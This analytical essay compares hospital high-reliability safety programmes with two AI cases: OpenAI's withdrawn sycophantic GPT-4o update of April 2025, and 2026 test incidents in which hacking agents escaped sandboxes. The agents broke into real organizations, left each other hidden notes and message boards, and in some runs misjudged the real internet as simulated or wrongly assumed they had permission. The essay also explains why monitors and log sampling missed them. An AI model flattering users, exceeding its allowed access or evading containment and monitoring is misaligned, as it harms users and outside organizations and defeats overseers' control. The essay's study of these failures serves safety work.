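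The closest equivalent in the VA review to a sailor's power to halt flight operations is the surgical "time out", a planned pause in which the team checks, for example, that it has the right patient. Because the pause is scheduled, nobody needs courage to call it, but it doesn't help a junior nurse who sees something wrong ten minutes later.

These programmes can be expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Some of the improvement at such a hospital may come simply from having more people working on safety.

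### The safety organizing scale

Researchers must measure the habits the theory describes before they can test whether those habits go with safer care. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) turned Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles into nine statements about a nursing unit. Nurses rate each statement from 1 to 7. One statement is that nurses handing over to the next shift usually discuss what to look out for, and another is that nurses have a good "map" of each other's skills.

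The researchers surveyed 1,685 nurses, about half of those they approached, on 125 units in 13 Catholic hospitals. For 94 units, they compared each unit's average score with the medication errors and patient falls that its staff reported over the next six months. They adjusted for the number of patients per nurse, the type of unit, and the nurses' education and experience, among other things.

Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 49% fewer reported medication errors (*b* = −0.678) and 47% fewer reported falls (*b* = −0.629), because the model multiplies the expected number of reports by e^*b* for each point. However, a full point is a large difference between units, since the standard deviation in a closely related sample was 0.35. A unit that far above average would have about 21% fewer reported medication errors.

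That sample comes from a second paper, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), which studied 1,033 nurses on 78 units in ten hospitals. The hospital system and survey months were the same as in the first paper, so the second is not independent confirmation. The average unit reported 12 medication errors in six months. Units with high scores on the scale reported fewer errors mainly where nurses trusted their manager or where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a particular condition. Among high-scoring units, those that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors than those that did not, and those with high trust reported about one fewer than those with low trust.

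The result for pathways fits what the Berkeley group saw on the flight deck, where listeners could catch a wrong setting because they knew the right one. A pathway similarly gives nurses a description of normal treatment. But the unadjusted correlation between the scale and reported errors was weak (−0.18), and with 78 units it could be due to chance. A survey also cannot show what caused the association, since a calm, well-run unit may have time both to discuss mistakes and to avoid them.

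### Why reports can rise as care gets safer

Both papers used counts of reported errors, but most errors go unreported. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. At those rates, a unit that reported 12 errors would have made between 80 and 240.

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a unit makes 200 errors in six months and reports 6% of them, or 12. A safety programme then prevents a quarter of the errors and persuades nurses to report 12% of the rest. The unit now reports 18 of its 150 errors, so it looks 50% worse although it has become 25% safer. If instead a harsh new manager frightens the nurses into reporting only 3% of the original 200 errors, reports fall to six and the unit looks twice as safe, although it makes as many errors as before.

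High-reliability programmes try to increase the reporting of errors while reducing the errors themselves. Children's Hospitals Today (2018) reports that staff at Yale New Haven Children's Hospital went from reporting one event a month to 29 in the first three months of a safety project, and explains that the numbers "had to go up to go down." Crandall (2018) describes a programme at Children's National in Washington that set out to increase reports. Encouraging reports is sensible because staff can't learn from errors they never hear about. But if a hospital counts a rise in reports as success in the first year and a fall as success in the third, it can interpret almost any result as success.

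Vogus and Sutcliffe's first paper offers weak evidence of the reporting effect. Each extra point of trust in the manager was associated with 22% more reported medication errors but only 6% more reported falls, and the latter increase could easily be chance. Trusting a manager seems unlikely to make nurses give the wrong drug, and nurses can keep quiet about a wrong dose more easily than about a fall, so trust probably increased reporting. The two estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

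Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that their counts reflect safety, because units with more reports also received lower safety ratings from their managers. This is weak support, since the managers presumably knew about the reports. A better defence is that open discussion of mistakes should encourage reporting. If it does, units with high scores report a larger share of their errors, and the true difference in errors is bigger than the difference in counts.

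### Falls in serious harm

Many hospitals judge their programmes by serious safety events, which are harder to overlook than less serious ones. Cincinnati Children's defines a serious safety event as a variation from expected practice followed by death, moderate or severe permanent harm, or significant temporary harm. Hospitals usually report the rate of these events per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatients.

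*A comprehensive patient safety program can significantly reduce preventable harm* (2013) reports that this rate fell 83% at Nationwide Children's between 2010 and 2012, from 1.15 to 0.19. A broader count of preventable harm fell 53%, from 150 events in one quarter to 71, but the starting figure was a peak, which makes the drop look larger. Mortality fell from 1.0% to 0.75%, even though patients were, if anything, slightly sicker. The drop in mortality is the most persuasive result because deaths don't depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

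The improvement seems to have lasted. Nationwide Children's says on its website that it went from about one serious event a quarter to more than 600 days without any in 2022 and 2023. At the old rate, only about one event in 700 would be followed by a gap that long, so it was probably not luck. The hospital also says that its rate rose at first because staff were reporting more, which shows that even serious events can go unreported.

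The VA reviewers report a 67% fall over four years at Cincinnati Children's, from a starting rate of 0.9. Staff thought that learning and feedback had improved, but they saw no change in whether people were punished for errors, and communication had become less open. High-reliability theory depends on people speaking up, so it doesn't easily explain an improvement alongside less open communication. Perhaps some of the specific measures worked without much change in the surrounding culture.

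Counting serious events also takes judgment. *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* (Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman, 2022) reports responses from 82 hospitals in a network that was sent seven deliberately difficult cases. In one case, doctors started a critically ill newborn on a heart drug at three times the typical dose, which was still within the permitted range, and the baby's heart stopped. Of 78 hospitals, 41 called this a departure from accepted practice, 18 did not, and 19 were unsure. A hospital whose reviewers became slightly more lenient could lower its rate of serious events without preventing any harm.

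Four programmes in the VA review reported reductions of 55–100% in serious events, and all four had hired the same consultants, Healthcare Performance Improvement. The firm also wrote the classification that 67 of Poppy and colleagues' 82 hospitals use to decide what counts as a serious event. This is a good reason to check the results against a measure such as mortality, though it isn't evidence of bad faith.

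### Comparisons with other hospitals

None of the studies in the VA review compared hospitals that adopted a programme with hospitals that went without one over the same period, so a general trend can look like an effect of the programme. AONL's *Study finds patient safety measures surpass pre-pandemic levels*, from an association of nurse leaders, describes research on 715 American hospitals in which deaths fell significantly after the COVID-19 pandemic, resuming an earlier improvement. Many hospitals would therefore have improved without a new programme. Trends can also hide a benefit. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (Ehret, Hemway and colleagues, 2025) reports that serious events rose at children's hospitals across the country after a surge of patients in late 2022 and subsequent staff departures. A good programme that began just before the surge might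 have seemed ineffective.

Hospitals also tend to start programmes after a bad period. Cravero and Martin's *Supporting Safer Surgery* describes one at Lurie Children's in Chicago that followed 13 serious events in 21 months. If a hospital's true average were eight events in 21 months, it would still have 13 or more in about 6% of such periods by chance alone. After a period with 13, the next would average eight, a 38% improvement, even if the programme had no effect.

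The hospitals that join safety networks are not typical either. AHRQ PSNet's *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm* (2018), a government summary, notes that members of one large network volunteered and paid an annual fee. Eight of nine common kinds of harm became less frequent in that network between 2012 and 2015. In a later analysis of 99 member hospitals that adjusted for existing trends, membership was associated with improvement in only three of eight kinds of harm.

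In the most recent review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (2026), Morales, Hilton and colleagues found eleven studies published since 2016. They concluded that high-reliability practices improve patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies and acknowledged that results for serious events are mixed. The results look less mixed when the studies are grouped by what each used for comparison.

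| Programme | Compared with | Result for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide Children's, 2010–2012 | Its own earlier record | 83% fewer serious events |
| 32 children's hospitals, 2012–2015 | Their own earlier record | 32% fewer serious events |
| Truman VA hospital, 2016–2018 | All VA hospitals | No change in serious events |
| 18 VA hospitals, from 2019 | 121 VA hospitals that started later | No significant difference |
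| 25 children's hospitals | One another, at one point in time | No association with the overall high-reliability score |

Hospitals improved a great deal on their own past, but not measurably on other hospitals. (Morales and colleagues' discussion lists Truman among the hospitals where serious events fell, but their own table shows no change.)

The programmes may still have worked, because serious events are rare enough that a real improvement is easy to miss. A hospital that averages nine a year will have anywhere from four to fourteen in most years. Truman's mortality and complication rates did improve compared with other VA hospitals. In the 25 children's hospitals, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) found less harm where safety culture, one component of the score, was higher. But the study tested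 several components, which makes one positive result weaker evidence.

*Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 139 VA hospitals, but it also has flaws. It compared the first 18 hospitals to start the VA's programme with the rest, which all started within the next two years, so any benefit would soon have appeared in both groups. The VA had also chosen the first 18 partly because they were already performing well, which left them less room to improve.

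Reports and close calls rose at those 18 hospitals. Events that caused less serious harm also rose slightly there but fell elsewhere. Morales and colleagues think better reporting probably explains the increase. They may be right, but anyone could offer the same explanation if care had become worse.

In 2019, the VA reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low, and that still seems fair. These practices probably help some hospitals, and they clearly get people to report more. Nobody has shown how much of the fall in serious harm is due to them.

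### Known harms and new ones

Most of this evidence concerns harms that hospitals already know well. Nationwide Children's tracks drug errors, pressure injuries, and infections from catheters and surgery, and its prevention plans for each are a form of foresight. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Safety coaches take off at Cincinnati Children's*, Stephen Muething, the hospital's chief quality officer, credited its success mainly to "predicting harm." Even the safety organizing scale includes an item on whether nurses spend time identifying activities they don't want to go wrong.

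Detection still matters in individual cases. A nurse who knows the right dose can stop a wrong one, whatever caused the error, much as sailors could with the arresting gear.

It is much less clear whether hospitals have become better at noticing new kinds of failure. The studies count events by severity or by known type, so a hospital could improve on every measure and still be slow to recognize an unfamiliar fault. Reports should help, and the Yale team wanted more of them partly to look for trends.

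Someone also has to act on the reports. In another case that Poppy and colleagues based on real incidents, a syringe pump failed while giving adrenaline to a fragile patient after heart surgery. Staff had reported earlier faults, but the hospital had no record of any maintenance since. A hospital could measure how well it handles new problems by tracking how many reports of a fault arrive, and how much time passes, before someone fixes it.

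## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

A change to a popular chatbot can affect hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas hospitals harm patients one at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because it flattered users too heavily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and the second explains in some detail why the company's tests did not stop the release.

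### From release to rollback

According to that second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The new version also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

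By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its fuller account followed on 2 May.

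### What the tests covered

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Automated evaluations scored its answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks".

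The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems, but no test for sycophancy counted in the launch decision. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

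It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning from the team best placed to give it.

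The trial results were a poor reason to overrule even a vague warning. People would probably give more thumbs-up ratings to either a better model or a more flattering one, so the ratings couldn't show which OpenAI had built. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so the trial shared a weakness with the training, just as the carrier sailors' checks all depended on one table. The testers instead compared the replies with what OpenAI wanted the model to do. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

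In OpenAI's defence, unease about a model's tone is a weak signal, and testers may have felt the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But holding one back for another week of testing would have done little harm, so even a warning that usually proved false would have been worth acting on.

### How the reward signals combined

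In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights shape how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

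Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point higher than a flattering one, and three separate changes each move the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training begins to favour it. An engineer who tested each change alone would see the honest reply score higher in every test.

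This resembles the unexpected interactions that Perrow described, but OpenAI did test the combined version before release. Its tests couldn't reliably detect flattery. The explanation is also tentative, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not give the weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

### Why this failure was easy to catch

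People had foreseen sycophancy, but not this cause of it. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and OpenAI had a guideline that its models should avoid it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem before the release, and users recognized the sycophancy almost at once. OpenAI changed the system prompt about three days after the release began and finished restoring the old version after about five.

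The episode is a partial success for high-reliability theory. Users could see that something was wrong without knowing about reward signals, and OpenAI could restore the old version before it understood the cause. But the company failed to practise Weick and Sutcliffe's deference to expertise, because it gave more weight to the metrics than to the testers' judgement.

The conditions for detection were also very favourable. Flattery is visible in a single reply, and most people can recognize it when it is this crude. The large number of users also helped. If one user in 10,000 complains publicly, a trial with 10,000 people will produce about one complaint, while a release to 500 million will produce 50,000. But OpenAI could have detected the problem with far fewer users. At that rate, releasing the update to 1% of users for the weekend would have produced about 500 complaints without exposing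 everyone else to it.

Finally, OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version, so it could replace the new one everywhere without asking users to do anything. Few technologies are so easy to withdraw. But a rollback can't undo harm that has already happened or fix problems that the old version also had.

The version OpenAI restored was from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It didn't replace the model with the less flattering GPT-5 until August.

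### Harm to vulnerable users

OpenAI had an early sign of a more serious problem in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of distress. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, cites press reports that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, and argues that the April update made this much worse.

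By November, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August.

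OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not measure whether ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, since many would have been unwell anyway. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

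A small trial would probably miss an increase in harm this rare. Suppose an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. With 10,000 people on each version, the company would expect about seven cases on the old one and ten or eleven on the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed on each version is

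*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives about 112,000 people on each version, or more if the method of identifying cases makes mistakes. OpenAI could have run a trial of this size with less than one in 2,000 of its weekly users. It had enough people to detect such an increase, but it was not yet measuring the harm.

OpenAI could not rely on complaints either. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret of the universe is likely to rate the conversation highly. The damage can also build up over weeks through replies that seem merely kind when read one at a time. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

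| | Obvious flattery | Harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone foresee it? | Yes, but not how this update would cause it | Yes, OpenAI staff discussed similar risks in 2020 |
| Who noticed it? | Some testers, then the public | People who wrote to OpenAI, then families and journalists |
| How long did it take? | Days | Months, and in some cases more than a year |
| What contained it? | New instructions and a rollback | New models and safeguards, gradually and in part |

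The warnings in 2020 concerned Replika, an app for creating AI companions that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

Cases were still emerging in 2026. In July, a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general filed suits accusing the company of various illegal practices (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco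 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). These are allegations, and they don't all concern the same model, but they show how long it can take for possible harm to come to public attention.

### Whether tests now catch sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to its testers, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also addressed the April mistake directly by saying it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

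The company then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. If the test used the same scoring method as the training, it may have missed the same kinds of flattery. Early measurements of real conversations are more reassuring, because sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

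Other developers also measure sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on the company's ten-point sycophancy scale, slightly better than the 1.77 of Opus 5. But a good score on one test can be misleading. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models scored close to 0% on an older sycophancy test, and attributes this to the test having become too easy. On a different test, one model under ordinary prompting went along with the user's framing of a problem, a subtler kind of sycophancy, in five of ten cases.

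Users still encounter milder sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give some reasons for optimism in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people to make a range of economic decisions and let some consult a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Users also found a version designed to be more sycophantic less useful. The chatbot was about as sycophantic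 as the average of 102 other models, and newer models were no worse than older ones. But if 0.07% of the participants were vulnerable to psychosis or mania, the experiment would have included only about one such person, so it can't show whether sycophancy is safe for people with that vulnerability.

OpenAI has also developed a way to look for failures its tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have a new model write a new one. They search the new replies for unfamiliar problems and estimate how common each will be after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, one of the four, they finalized their predictions before seeing any data from real use.

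This method might well have exposed the flattery of April 2025, which was so common in ordinary conversations. It is less suited to harm that develops slowly, because the new model writes only one reply and the user never responds to it. Outside researchers also can't easily check the results. OpenAI acknowledges that the best evidence about how models behave often comes from private conversations that only the models' developers can see.

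A harmless quirk shows that reward signals can still have unexpected effects. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the source was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A mention was therefore about 78 times as likely in a "Nerdy" reply as in any other. The habit then spread to other personalities through further training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, though employees noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing that model in the company's coding tool.

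OpenAI now tests for the more serious harms before release, but it still has to decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that, in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from a new default model for ChatGPT broke the company's rules, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. Trials with real users showed no increase in harmful replies, and OpenAI released the model, promising to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the company went ahead after favourable results from users despite a warning from another source, but this time the trials had measured harmful replies directly.

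## AI models that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, models from several AI developers broke into real organizations' computers during tests. Anyone who used ChatGPT in late April 2025 could see its flattery, but few people were watching these tests, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months. The testers wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so they had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most testers relied on a sandbox, a closed test environment, to keep the models off the internet. The models ran as agents, taking one action after another on a computer, often for many hours, with nobody directing them.

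### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its live service and reached some internal data and passwords. The company could not tell whose AI it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models had escaped from the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broken in to get them.

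Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes the company's later reconstruction, they stayed for about two and a half days, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July.

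noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* divides the roughly 17,600 recorded actions by day. The agents took 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, or one every eleven seconds, so a person who needed an hour to answer an alert would have fallen about 320 actions behind. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, about 94% of the recorded actions had already taken place. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had cost it time.

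Investigators then tried to analyse the record of the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Nobody had planned for this. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in about a week earlier.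 According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people close to the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hack while it was happening.

### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. According to a technical report it published later, they began in May, when agents in training lacked files they needed for their tasks. The agents started leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant only to supply software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in this server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

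On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got onto the internet through a different flaw. They also built a new message board out of folder names.

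Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People at OpenAI had detected the trouble at least three times, so the failure was mostly in how they responded. The repairs made in early July, like NORAD's after November 1979, closed the routes that had already caused trouble but left others open.

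The purpose of the test helps explain the decision of 27 June. Sailors on a flight deck notice trouble because it departs from routine, but attacks are routine in a hacking test. An attack on the wrong machine looks much like an attack on the right one, and only someone who knows the test's boundary can tell them apart. The responders knew that the agents had turned a supply server into a route to other machines, which should have been enough reason to stop the run. Stopping it would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results.

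According to OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and responders described it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not appreciate that it existed or why it mattered. This failure of information to reach the right people resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

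The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. In the last, an internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for others, and broke into a real company's systems.

Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built these tests, both thought that the test machines were offline. They had misunderstood each other about who was providing what, and the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic also told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The company, the contractor and the models were all relying on the same false assumption, so none of them could correct the others. Trying to open a public web page from each machine before the test would have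 exposed the mistake.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the review could have missed the problem.

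By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and an organization with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring too. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems, but it had invested in detection, and that attack was far larger and noisier.

A safeguard did work against one part of the harm. Mythos 5 had put its package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's automated security removed it within an hour, without anyone there having to know that an AI had written it or why. By then, 15 systems had installed and run the package. In September, Anthropic wrote that all 15 probably belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. But one firm's scanner leaked its passwords, and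 the model used them to enter the firm's database.

PyPI removed the harmful package, but this did not stop the model, which was preparing another when its session reached a time limit. Anthropic did not learn of the incident from the removal.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked one set. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's machine, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

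The mistake occurred in choosing which records to read, before anyone had read the transcript. Hazard analysts face the same difficulty when they work from an incomplete list.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It first flagged the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed all of these and found the four known incidents again, but no other case as serious.

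A search like this can easily produce more false alarms than real cases. If the second check wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would raise about 920 false alarms in addition to flagging the seven runs that made up the four incidents, so only one alarm in 132 would be real. For at least half the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag no more than one harmless transcript in 1.3 million.

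People can review 920 false alarms from a one-time search. At an hour each, this would take one person about half a year, or a team of ten less than three weeks. Reading all 9.2 million flagged transcripts at the same pace would take about 5,000 working years, so the search would have been impossible without an AI reviewer. Live monitoring needs a much lower error rate, because each false alarm may interrupt somebody's work. At this search's error rate, a live monitor covering all 481 million transcripts would have wrongly interrupted 48,100 of them.

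How many real cases the search missed is harder to know. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that misses one such incident in three would still find all four about 20% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. The first check looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a serious failure that left none. Planting realistic invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds would give a better measure.

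### Models that saw the signs

Nobody was following the logs during Anthropic's four incidents, so only the model could have noticed in time that its target was real. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. But more than 450 actions after it started breaking into other machines, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

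In July, Anthropic took some comfort from this because the model that stopped was the newest of the three. In September, it reported that when researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 57% chance of still being at work after 100 actions and a 6% chance after 500. If its choices were not independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic now says the good outcome may have been lucky.

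Mythos 5 suspected much earlier that it was on the real internet. When it ran into PyPI's bot protection while trying to sign up, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and then that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It later argued that the whole internet was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it thought they were scripted actors in the exercise.

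Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognize the evidence, but it seems to have stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When researchers told the model to keep to the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

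Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed the company had agreed to take part. When researchers interrupted replays to ask whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had.

A second reader is therefore useful even if it is the same model, provided it doesn't start from the first one's conclusions. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's run if that model had not written about the harm it was doing. A developer may need one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions.

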